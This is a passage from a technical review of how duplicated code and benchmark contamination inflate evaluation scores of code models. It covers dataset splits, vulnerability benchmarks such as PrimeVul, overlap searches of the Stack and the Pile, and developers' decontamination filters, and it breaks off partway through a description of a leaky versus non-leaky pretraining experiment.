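| JsNice, accuracy | 55.0 | 34.4 | −37% | 29.4 |
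| Code2vec, F1 | 51.0 | 44.7 | −12% | 46.0 |
| Documentation model, BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | −11% | – |

F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

Removing copies lowers accuracy most on identifiers and string literals. Keywords and punctuation are easy to predict in any file, but a name that a programmer invented is hard to predict unless it appeared in the training data, and copies make such names appear more often. The neural network's accuracy on identifiers was about twice as high with copies as without them.

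Allamanis argues that the fair comparison is between the second and third columns, because those scores come from the same trained model. A retrained model has also seen less data, and it is unclear how much of any change in its score comes from that. Retraining made little difference except to JsNice, which lost another five points, possibly because its default settings did not suit a smaller training set.

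Even the fair comparison has a weakness, because the two test sets contain different files. Many of the duplicates in JavaScript-150k are configuration files, which a model might find easy without having seen a copy, so part of the drop in score may come from removing easy files. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) applies it to models that rate image captions. The researchers divide the training images into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts. For every item, four models have seen the image and one has not, so comparing their scores on the same items measures how much having seen the image changes the score. The effect of the same duplicates varied widely between models.

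The duplication rate alone does not predict how far a score will fall. JsNice lost 37% of its score on JavaScript-150k and code2vec lost 12% on Java-Large, although the two datasets have nearly the same duplication rate. One reason is that the rate is based on files, while the score is based on predictions. To lift JsNice's accuracy from 34.4 to 55.0, the copied files would need to hold at least 31% of the variables, even if JsNice named every one of them correctly. In C#-19, by contrast, about a tenth of the files are duplicates, but most of these are semi-automatically generated and contain few variables to choose between. Only 0.5% of the data points were duplicates for the task of picking the right variable at a given place, and Allamanis left the task out.

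Copies also affect scores less when they do not contain the answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests a model that judges whether a problem has been translated correctly into a formal encoding. Problems received new identifiers when the data was rebuilt, so the benchmark and the training data share no identifiers, but 298 of the 950 benchmark items (31%) repeat a training problem word for word. Removing those items lowers the detection score only from 0.961 to 0.955, probably because the model has to judge the encoding rather than the problem, and only 44 items also repeat a training encoding.

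### Which models gain most from copies

Allamanis also varied the size of the neural network by changing the length of the vectors that represent each token. Larger networks had a wider gap between their scores with and without copies, both for identifiers and for tokens overall. He attributes this to larger networks using their extra capacity to memorise duplicates. If so, comparing two models on duplicated data can favour the larger one merely because it memorised more duplicates.

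In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found a different pattern in SecretBench, a collection of passwords, keys and similar secrets from GitHub repositories, each with its surrounding code. Applying Allamanis's thresholds to 23,352 items, they found that 59% had an exact copy in the set and another 9% had a near-duplicate. They then scored four models under three conditions. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for guessing).

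| Model | All copies kept | One of each exact copy kept | Tested only on unique items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, all weights fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, original weights frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM (a small recurrent network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

GraphCodeBERT, the strongest model, lost the least after deduplication. This does not contradict Allamanis's result, because he changed only the size of one network, while Soltaniani and Ghafari compared different kinds of models. Unlike the LSTM and the random forest, GraphCodeBERT was pre-trained on 2.3 million functions from CodeSearchNet, which may have taught it patterns that carry over to new code. But CodeSearchNet and SecretBench both come from public repositories, so the pre-training data may also have included some of the test code,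 and removing copies from SecretBench changes only the fine-tuning data.

### How to build a split

Instead of deleting copies, a researcher can group near-duplicates and assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. Groups can also be based on relations other than similarity. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) keeps every class in the same set as its ancestors and descendants, because a class inherits code from its ancestors.

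Copies within the training set and within the test set remain, and Allamanis suggests giving them less weight. If a file occurs c times in a set, each copy gets a weight of 1/c, both in training and in the score. In the example of ten files, the two copies of each repeated file would count half each, and the score would return to 50%. This weighting does not correct for cross-set duplicates, because the model has still seen those test files in training.

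**Splitting by project.** A simpler rule is to put all of a project's files on the same side of the split, which keeps copies within a project together without a duplicate detector. In Java-Large, this reduced the share of test files with a copy in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining copies are of files copied from one project to another, so a project split still needs deduplication.

A project split also makes the test harder for reasons unrelated to copying, since projects differ in their naming conventions and internal libraries. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) trained four models to detect vulnerable Java methods and scored them on four splits. The last split holds out whole families of weaknesses, such as cross-site scripting. The table gives their F1 scores.

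| Model | Random | By project | By date | By weakness family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 | – |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.118 |

The zeros mean that CodeBERT labelled every method as safe at the default threshold. Szolnoki and Antal also made a fifth split after removing near-duplicates at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, and it was equivalent to the random split. This would imply that near-duplicates had no part in the fall from 0.446 to 0.298, which is hard to believe. The dataset contains 4,964 patched methods alongside their vulnerable versions, and many of these pairs presumably differ by only a line or two, so a filter at 0.8 should have found some. Szolnoki and Antal concede that the dataset needs stronger detection of duplicates across projects.

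Training on older code and testing on newer code imitates how people use a tool. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports on a model that predicts how soon programmers will delete a line. Its concordance, the share of pairs of lines it puts in the right order, was 0.83 when the lines were split by file, about 0.75 when they were split by directory or by commit (a recorded set of changes), and 0.72 when the model was trained on the past and tested on the future. Lines from the same commit tend to last for similar lengths of time, and splitting by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. These lines need not be copies of one another, so a search for duplicates would not have exposed the problem.

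A single cutoff date does not give a reliable figure. Across five cutoffs, the forward score for deletion ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. Allamanis points out that a date split still needs deduplication, because a developer can paste old code into a new file.

In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) tried deleting copies from the training set and from the test set of VulRepair, a model that repairs vulnerable functions. Its dataset combines two older collections, BigVul and CVEfixes, that share many items. After removing repeats within each set, they found that 796 of the 1,615 test items had an exact copy in the training set. They retrained the model six times for each condition and counted a repair as correct only if it matched the developers' fix exactly.

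| Condition | Training items | Test items | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% |
| Copies deleted from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% |
| Copies deleted from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% |

Either way, most of the original score disappears. Yadav and Wilson attribute the difference between 8.9% and 13.2% to the larger training set in the last row. But the test items also differ, and the 796 items with copies may be harder than the others for a model that was not trained on the copies. Deleting copies from the training set keeps the test set whole, so the result can be compared with other models' results on the same items, but it requires retraining. Deleting them from the test set requires no retraining, so it is the only practical choice for someone evaluating a large pre-trained model, but it leaves a smaller test set that may no longer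 be typical.

A simple way to check for remaining overlap is to test a method that can only memorise. Allamanis recommends a nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the most similar training item and copies its answer. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) tested this kind of baseline on English text in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*. It was right 90% of the time when sorting a set of news articles by topic, compared with 95% for a fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande, a set of reasoning puzzles with two possible answers, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A high score suggests overlap but doesn't prove it, because articles on the same topic resemble each other even when none were copied. Kambhatla and colleagues also suggest reporting separate scores for the test items that this baseline gets right and those it gets wrong.

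### Splits made deliberately hard

A random split spreads similar items over both sides. The opposite approach makes the two sides as different as possible. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Finding the most different split exactly would take too much computation, so they approximated it by picking an item at random, making its nearest neighbours the test set, and training on everything else. They repeated this five times. Near-duplicates are close neighbours, so most of them end up on the same side.

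A hard split could understate a model's ability, because real inputs rarely differ that much from the training data. To check this, Søgaard and colleagues also collected new samples that users would expect the model to handle, such as articles from another newspaper or headlines from a later year. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a simple baseline, except in the translation quality row, which gives the size of the error.

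| Task | Random split | Hard split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

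The random split overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. The hard split overestimated it in four and underestimated it in three, but was closer on average. Hard splits therefore don't generally understate ability, at least on these tasks, though the emoji result shows that they can understate it by a lot. All seven tasks use ordinary language, so whether the same holds for code is an open question.

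A score on a hard split is better read as a stress test than as a forecast. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022), a study of dividing words into their parts, tried hard splits on Persian and Russian. It argues that the scores are not directly comparable with those from random splits, because a hard split makes the test set as different as possible from the training set. A split can also be easier than it looks. In JavaVulBench, UniXcoder scored higher on unseen families of weaknesses (0.345) than on unseen projects (0.298).

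### PrimeVul and the detection of vulnerabilities

The best-known drop in scores in this area comes from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, on the older dataset BigVul, and it reached an F1 of 68.3% there. That fine-tuned model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul. Fine-tuning on PrimeVul instead raised the score to 18.1%. The drop can't be attributed to removing copies alone, because Ding and colleagues changed three things at once.

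The PrimeVul paper reports that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul had an exact copy in the training set, as did 18.9% in CVEfixes. DiverseVul still had 3.3%, mainly because its makers hashed the functions without first normalising the spacing. PrimeVul's makers strip all spaces and line breaks before hashing, which removes copies that differ only in spacing but leaves those with a renamed variable. Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) gives 54% for CVEfixes because it counts repeated pairs of vulnerable and fixed code throughout the dataset.

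The second change was better labeling. Older datasets label every function that a security fix touches as vulnerable, but programmers often tidy up other code in the same commit. An earlier manual check, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that only 25% of the functions BigVul labels as vulnerable really are. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the public description of the flaw points to it. In samples of 50, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%.

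The third change was to split the data by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and to keep all functions from the same commit in the same set. A random split can put the fixed version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set. It can also put similar functions in different sets when one commit fixed the same mistake in each of them in the same way.

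Ding and colleagues did not test the three changes one at a time. The closest to a separate measurement is an earlier experiment by Croft and colleagues (2023) in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*. They trained LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, on four datasets with random splits, used Allamanis's tool to remove cross-set duplicates from the test sets, and reported scores as Matthews correlation coefficients.

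| Dataset | With copies | Without copies | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0% |
| Devign | 0.284 | 0.244 | −14% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 0.909 | 0.814 | −10% |
| D2A | 0.774 | 0.141 | −82% |

D2A is an extreme case, averaging 57 duplicates per distinct function. On BigVul, which Ding and colleagues compared with PrimeVul, removing copies made no difference. Wrong labels mattered much more there, as the model's precision on 70 BigVul functions fell by half when Croft and colleagues corrected the labels by hand. The sample was small and the model was not StarCoder2, but these results suggest that copies account for little of StarCoder2's fall from 68% to 3%.

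Nobody has measured the effect of the date split on PrimeVul separately. In JavaVulBench, splitting by date cut UniXcoder's F1 by more than half and left DeepSeek-Coder's almost unchanged, so those results don't give a typical figure to apply to PrimeVul. F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable functions, which is only 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. When vulnerable functions are rarer, the same rate of false alarms produces a lower F1. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports that F1 fell by up to 91 points when four older detectors were moved to a more realistic dataset, but that comparison also changes the whole dataset at once.

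VulRepair lost at least two-thirds of its score when Yadav and Wilson removed exact copies from data that was partly BigVul, while LineVul lost nothing when copies were removed from BigVul itself. One reason is that copies were far more common in the combined data, where they affected half the test items. The tasks also differ, because a detector like LineVul only has to give a yes or no, which it can often get right without having seen a copy. VulRepair has to reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and a copy in the training set contains that fix.

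PrimeVul also has a test made of near-duplicates. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text, and a model gets credit only if it labels the first vulnerable and the second not vulnerable. The test depends on this similarity, because a model that relies on the code's general appearance will give both versions the same label. A deduplication tool that ignored labels would delete one function from each pair. Croft and colleagues avoided this by counting two functions as duplicates only if they had the same label.

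*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 200 of these pairs on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The models got 7 to 18% of the pairs right. *VulTriage* (2026), a system that gives the model extra information about the code and known weaknesses, got 147 of 435 pairs right, or 34%. Both studies used clean pairs, but neither shows what the models had seen in pre-training.

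Cichoń and Dmitruk also show that F1 is a poor guide to how many such pairs a model gets right. A model that flags every function gets no pair right but has an F1 of 0.67. Across six benchmarks and seven models, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions of a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) and hardly at all with how many pairs it got right (0.16). Two F1 scores can therefore differ because one model flags more functions, whether or not the data contains copies.

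### When copies belong in the test set

Removing copies gives the right score only for a tool that will be used on new code. The developers of JsNice told Allamanis that its users often submit bundles containing parts of well-known libraries in several versions. For those users, the 34.4% measured without copies underestimates the tool's accuracy. The 55.0% measured with copies is right only if the test set and the submissions contain the same share of copied code, so the developers would need to measure that share in the submissions before choosing a test set.

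A vulnerability scanner should also recognise copied code, because programmers copy old versions of libraries into their projects, including their known flaws. Its developers could report separate scores for copies of known flaws and for new code, because a single average would hide whether the scanner finds only flaws it has already seen.

The choice between splitting by file and splitting by project also depends on how the model will be used. When a company trains a completion tool on its own repositories and uses it there, the tool will complete new files in projects it was trained on. A split by file, with duplicates removed, is then closer to its task than a split by project. If the company plans to sell the tool to others, a split by project is the better guide.

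## Searching open training corpora for benchmark items

Searching a published training corpus identifies the benchmark items that a model may have seen. The difference between the model's scores on those items and on the rest gives a first estimate of how much the exposure helped. This estimate can be too high, because people copy simple and popular problems most often, so the overlapping items may be easier to begin with.

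### Eighty-three benchmarks in StarCoder's training data

StarCoder's training data comes from the Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. Zhou and colleagues compared 83 benchmarks with its 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files. They used MinHash with LSH to flag similar pairs, and programmers who checked the pairs rejected about seven in ten as duplicates. In two sets of Java code reviews, none of the 1,787 flagged pairs was a duplicate.

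| Language | Benchmarks | Items | Items with a confirmed copy | Share of all items | Average of the benchmarks' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 46,000 | 606 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Java | 27 | 42,000 | 816 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| C/C++ | 20 | 21,000 | 108 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Most benchmarks had little or no overlap, and a few had a lot. The last column contains the average rates that Zhou and colleagues highlight. These averages weight every benchmark equally, so QuixBugs, with only 40 items, contributes 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points for Python. QuixBugs also makes program repair look like the worst-affected task. The average over the nine program repair benchmarks is 12.5%, but it drops to 1.5% without QuixBugs.

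| Benchmark | Items with a copy | Rate | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs (program repair) | 40 of 40 | 100% | A copy of the benchmark's own repository |
| BigCloneBench (Java clones) | 508 of 912 | 55.7% | One repository, which matched 504 of the items |
| BugsInPy (program repair) | 55 of 501 | 11.0% | Six of the projects that supplied the bugs |
| CodeEditorBench, Python debugging | 38 of 356 | 10.7% | Solutions to problems from the practice site LeetCode |
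| SWE-bench Verified | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | GitHub issues |
| SWE-bench | 220 of about 2,520 | 8.7% | GitHub issues |

The SWE-bench total exceeds the 2,294 test tasks, presumably because it also includes development tasks. Zhou and colleagues list APPS at 10.8%, but they found copies of 108 of its 10,000 problems, which is 1.08%.

Some of these matches are more serious than others. A copy of QuixBugs includes the answers, because the benchmark contains both the faulty programs and their corrections, whereas a GitHub issue describes the problem but may not include the fix.

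Zhou and colleagues advise developers to leave out of training data any repository whose name includes the name of a benchmark or a site like LeetCode. This rule would have removed the copy of QuixBugs in PatrickShaw/QuixBugs but missed the BigCloneBench code in cragkhit/elasticsearch.

The programmers' checks removed false matches but could not recover copies that the program had missed. The program compared each benchmark item with whole files, so it would tend to miss a short function inside a long file. QuixBugs was easy to find partly because each of its programs is a separate short file. Defects4J comes from well-known public Java projects, yet only two of its 483 bugs had a match, either because the Stack left out most of that code or because the program missed it inside longer files.

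### HumanEval and MBPP in the Pile and the Stack

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of the Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. Their method can find a function inside a longer file.

1. They moved a window as long as the solution through the corpus, one character at a time, and scored each passage from 0 to 100 by its edit similarity to the solution.
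2. They scored the 500 closest passages again with Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees.
3. They kept the higher of the two scores and counted a solution as seen if any passage scored 100.

The first step reduces the computation needed, since running Dolos on all the Python files would have taken about 520,000 processor-hours for MBPP alone. The two scores also identify different copies. For example, one MBPP solution appears in the Stack with most of its lines commented out, so its edit similarity is 91 but its syntax-tree similarity is 0.

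By this measure, the Pile contains solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of the MBPP test set, and the Stack contains 18.9% and 20.8%. The Stack's developers had already removed files that matched strings from either benchmark, so the filter must have missed many of these solutions.

Two searches of essentially the same Python files, by Riddell and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, produced very different results. Riddell and colleagues found solutions to 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while Zhou and colleagues found copies of three. For MBPP, the counts were 104 of the 500 test problems for Riddell and colleagues and four of all 974 for Zhou and colleagues. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of Python problems, reports that a different detection tool flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set. This may be because the crowd workers who wrote MBPP could consult the internet. An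 overlap rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the matching rule is also given.

The more sensitive rule also produces more false matches. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more. Dolos gave a score of 100 to a function in the Stack that counts values of zero or less, which is nearly the opposite task. Other matches are real but could hardly help a model, because the code doesn't show which problem it solves. One problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the reference solution returns n − 1. That code appears in the corpus at least ten times, but StarCoderBase, the version of StarCoder that Riddell and colleagues tested, still got the problem wrong.

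Riddell and colleagues then removed the problems with a score of 100 and recalculated each model's accuracy. StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack and the other two models on the Pile.

| Model | MBPP, all problems | MBPP, seen problems removed | HumanEval, all problems | HumanEval, seen problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 41.6% | 33.8% | 30.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 19.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
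| Pythia-12B | 17.8% | 17.0% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

Removing the contaminated items did not change the order of the models, but their scores were far apart, and Riddell and colleagues cautioned that three models are too few for a general conclusion. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that models do rank differently on contaminated and uncontaminated test sets. Removing such items is more likely to change a ranking when the models have similar scores or were trained on different corpora.

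### Whether the overlapping problems are easier

Riddell and colleagues tried to separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty by comparing StarCoderBase, which had trained on the Stack, with CodeGen-NL, which had trained on the Pile. Of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in the Stack, only two also have one in the Pile. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 and, judging by its overall score, about 22% of the rest.

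The overlapping problems were therefore harder for a model not trained on the copies, and training on the copies is the more likely explanation for StarCoderBase's high score on them. StarCoderBase is also better at programming, but that alone would not reverse which group of problems is easier. If the 104 problems would also have been hard for StarCoderBase without the copies, removing them understates how much the copies inflated its score, because the remaining problems are easier.

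The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. The Pile contains solutions to 20 of its problems and the Stack to 31, but 16 problems are in both groups, so neither model can serve as an unexposed control for the other. StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the problems with a match in the Stack and 22.6% of the others. Some of that gap may well be due to difficulty, since a solution found in both corpora is probably common.

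The MBPP problems with a match in the Pile may also be easier than the rest. StarCoderBase solved 55.6% of these 18 problems and 41.1% of the others, even though 16 of the 18 have no perfect match in its own training data. However, a smaller StarCoderBase model did slightly worse on the 18 than on the others, and the two models' results on the 18 differ by only four answers.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison on APPS but did not control for difficulty. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the overlapping test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. The ratios were larger for the two smaller models. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and people may post more solutions to the easier ones, so the overlapping problems may have been easier on average.

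The numbers are also small. Given three attempts, StarCoder-7B solved 13.3% of the overlapping test problems. APPS has 108 overlapping problems across its training and test halves, so the model solved at most 14 of them. The result is consistent with a benefit from exposure, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of that benefit.

### How developers clean their own training data

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes removing files that contained problem descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, or text from three other benchmarks. The developers ignored spaces and line breaks when matching, which catches reformatted copies that the first StarCoder's filter would have missed. They did not apply the filter to software documentation or Wikipedia, and their list of benchmarks did not include SWE-bench, published the year before.

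Since then, developers have filtered against more benchmarks and used looser matching criteria. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes removing any data that shares a run of ten words with HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench or several other code benchmarks. This rule is simple to apply, but it can remove a document because of one common phrase.

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a more elaborate procedure using decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. For each document, decon looks for an eight-token run from a benchmark item and extends the match one token at a time. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely. The tool scores the question, answer and accompanying passage separately, so a document that repeats only the question gets a lower score than one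 that also repeats the answer and passage. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85.

The team scanned the data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reported results. Any matches for the other 190 remain in the data and could affect the models' scores on those benchmarks. The team does not list SWE-bench Verified among the benchmarks whose matches it removed from the pre-training data, although the same report claims a wide lead on it for two of the smaller models.

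*PrismaCoder* (2026) describes a narrower filter for a fine-tuning set of two million examples. Other models generated some of those examples and may have been trained on public benchmarks. The developers removed an example if its instruction shared a long run of tokens with a test instruction from any benchmark in their evaluation. The filter compares only instructions, so it would keep a copied solution attached to a new instruction.

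NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of post-training data for copied and reworded benchmark questions. The developers shortlisted pairs by shared n-grams and by embeddings, then had a language model judge each pair. To test the judge, they made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, with changes ranging from typing errors to translation, and mixed in a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects. The judge recognised 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It wrongly flagged only one harmless question.

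Few developers publish such a test, and without one, a low number of matches could mean either clean data or a weak search. Even in this test, the judge missed about a fifth of the altered GPQA questions. The developers also removed only the examples that the judge rated as severely contaminated.

### Matches that are not copies

Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes a dataset of private company code and an experiment in fine-tuning a model on part of it. Before training, Savenkov removed every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution, which eliminated 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%). Ten benchmark tasks accounted for all the matches, and 380 of the files matched the same task, the PHP version of an MBPP problem about splitting a list. Its solution contains a common programming idiom. The companies had never published the code, and Savenkov concludes that most of the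 matches were not copied solutions. He removed them anyway, preferring to lose some harmless files rather than miss a copy.

Very short items cause a different kind of false match. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) tested models that find code for 1C:Enterprise, a Russian business software platform, from descriptions in Russian. One part of their benchmark has 530 short queries paired with code, and a 13-gram search flagged 22.83% of the pairs as overlapping with the training data. For none of the pairs did the training data contain an exact copy of both query and code. The search flagged 46 queries because they were identical to training queries, but all 46 had at most 12 words and were generic titles such as "Copy an array". When a text has fewer than 13 words, the rule compares the whole text, so two people who choose the same obvious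 title produce a match. Many of the code matches were boilerplate.

Chesnokov and Mingazov then removed every flagged pair from both parts of the benchmark. Their model's score, which measures how near the top of the results the right code appears, went from 0.7366 to 0.7369 on the part with the short queries and from 0.4617 to 0.4653 on the other. The matches the search found had evidently not raised the scores, though the search would not have found paraphrases.

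False matches matter more when a developer deletes training data because of them. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examines this issue for mathematics problems. Detectors that recognise rewritten problems also flag many that are only mathematically related to a benchmark question. Removing every flagged problem takes out legitimate training material on the topic and may lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to contamination.

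### Why a few documents can cover much of a benchmark

Developers often report the share of training documents that they removed, which is usually tiny. The share of benchmark items with a match is more useful for judging a score, and it can be far larger. QuixBugs is the extreme case. All 40 items had copies in StarCoder's data, but the 84 matching pairs involved at most 84 of the 12 million Python files, or 0.0007%.

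The share of training documents that contain benchmark items and the share of benchmark items that appear in the training data have different denominators. Adding a billion unrelated documents to a corpus lowers the first but doesn't change the second. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the developers removed about 0.09% of their post-training examples, and that those examples matched 6.0% of the questions in the benchmarks they checked.

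One document can also contain many benchmark items. *FLUX* (2026), a report on a web-text corpus, found 243 contaminated documents out of about 62 million (0.0004%), but those documents matched 517 evaluation items. In *K2-Horizon*, 24 documents account for 137 matches with MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. A page that collects solutions to a benchmark would produce this pattern.

Conversely, many documents can contain the same item. In Savenkov's data, 907 files covered ten tasks. The K2 Team removed 341 documents that matched HumanEval+, which has only 164 problems. The count doesn't show whether those documents cover nearly the whole benchmark or repeat a few popular problems.

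The item rate also limits how much a score can change when the matched items are removed. If a share p of the items has a match, then

overall score − score without matched items = p × (score on matched items − score on the rest)

For StarCoderBase on MBPP, p is 0.208, and the model scores 71.2% on matched items and 33.8% on the others. Removing the matched items therefore lowers its score by 7.8 points, as in the table above. If p were 0.01, the drop could be at most one point, even if the model solved every matched item and none of the others. A document rate does not limit the drop in this way.

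### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no matches applies only to the corpus searched. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, applied the same 13-gram rule to samples of up to a million documents from four English corpora. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, 3.07% of items had a match in DCLM and 11.25% in FineWeb-Edu. A researcher who had searched only DCLM would have underestimated the overlap for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. A match also may not include the answer, since it may copy only the passage, which BoolQ gives the model during the test.

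A search result applies only to the matching rule used. The K2 Team states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a filter that removed examples only if they shared a 13-gram and had at least 60% similarity in token order. The filter removed 23 examples, and the report states that this does not prove the absence of contamination. *FLUX* describes its inputs as "contamination-free" after an n-gram search, but such a search cannot establish that.

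Finally, models are trained in several stages, and developers may search the data from only one. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI focused on decontaminating the data used after the main pre-training run, because earlier experiments suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. This was a sensible use of limited effort, but it left the larger, earlier corpus less thoroughly cleaned. Savenkov cleaned his fine-tuning data but started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so his search could not show what that base model had already been trained on.

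Overlap can also persist when developers reuse a dataset. KodCode's developers reported 94 potentially contaminated questions in their collection of programming problems for training models, and explained which ones they had excluded for their own evaluation. *ReMaRL* (2026) describes an audit that found a near-copy of HumanEval problem 117 in KodCode-Light-RL-10K, a smaller set from the same source. Both versions ask for a function called `select_words` that picks out words with a given number of consonants, and they use the same example about Mary and her little lamb. The researchers set aside 156 training problems in all, but stress that many were uncertain matches or common exercises.

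The researchers also inspected the published code for three other training methods whose developers reported using KodCode. GDPO's code keeps any problem with at least three tests, so the near-copy, which has six, passes this filter. The researchers found no step in that code that removes benchmark problems. The other two releases did not include the code that loads the programming problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers filtered the problems.

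## Training models with and without the overlap

A researcher who fine-tunes a base model can remove every match between the fine-tuning set and the test set, but the base model's weights already reflect its pre-training data. If that data included test items, only the base model's developer can remove them, which requires training the model again.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the base model saw a share c of the test items, and the fine-tuned model solves those items at a rate m. Then

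accuracy on unseen items = (observed accuracy − c × m) / (1 − c)

If a model scores 70% overall and solves 95% of the test items it saw in training, its accuracy on the unseen items depends on how much of the test it saw. That accuracy is about 64% if it saw a fifth of the test, 45% if it saw half, and only 2% if it saw 73%. Riddell and colleagues could measure both the share of MBPP that StarCoderBase had seen and its accuracy on those items because the Stack is public. When the pre-training data is undisclosed, the share seen is unknown, and a clean fine-tuning set does not help to estimate it.

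The formula does not show how much exposure raised the score, because the model might have solved many of the seen items anyway. If it would have solved a fraction m₀ of them without exposure, exposure added c × (m − m₀) to the score. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.95, that is one percentage point if m₀ is 0.90 and seven if m₀ is 0.60. Measuring m₀ requires a second model, trained identically except without those items. Researchers have trained such pairs, though most are far smaller than the models people use today.

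### A leaky and a non-leaky model

Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on code in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*. They first compared CodeSearchNet, a pre-training dataset for several code models, with five fine-tuning datasets. Using Allamanis's tool and thresholds, they found near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet for 22.8% of CodeTrans (Java methods with C# translations), 15.0% of Python-150 (Python functions with documentation) and 13.8% of TL-CodeSum (Java methods with documentation). The share was below 5% for the other two, FunCom and BigCloneBench.

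They then trained a leaky and a non-leaky version of two small models.

1. Both versions trained on the same 100,000 functions from CodeSearchNet. The leaky version also trained on the 29,000 functions that overlap with the fine-tuning datasets, and the non-leaky version on 29,000 that do not.
2. Both versions then went through identical fine-tuning, on data without duplicates between its own training and test sets.
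3. The researchers scored both versions on the test items that the leaky version had seen in pre-training.

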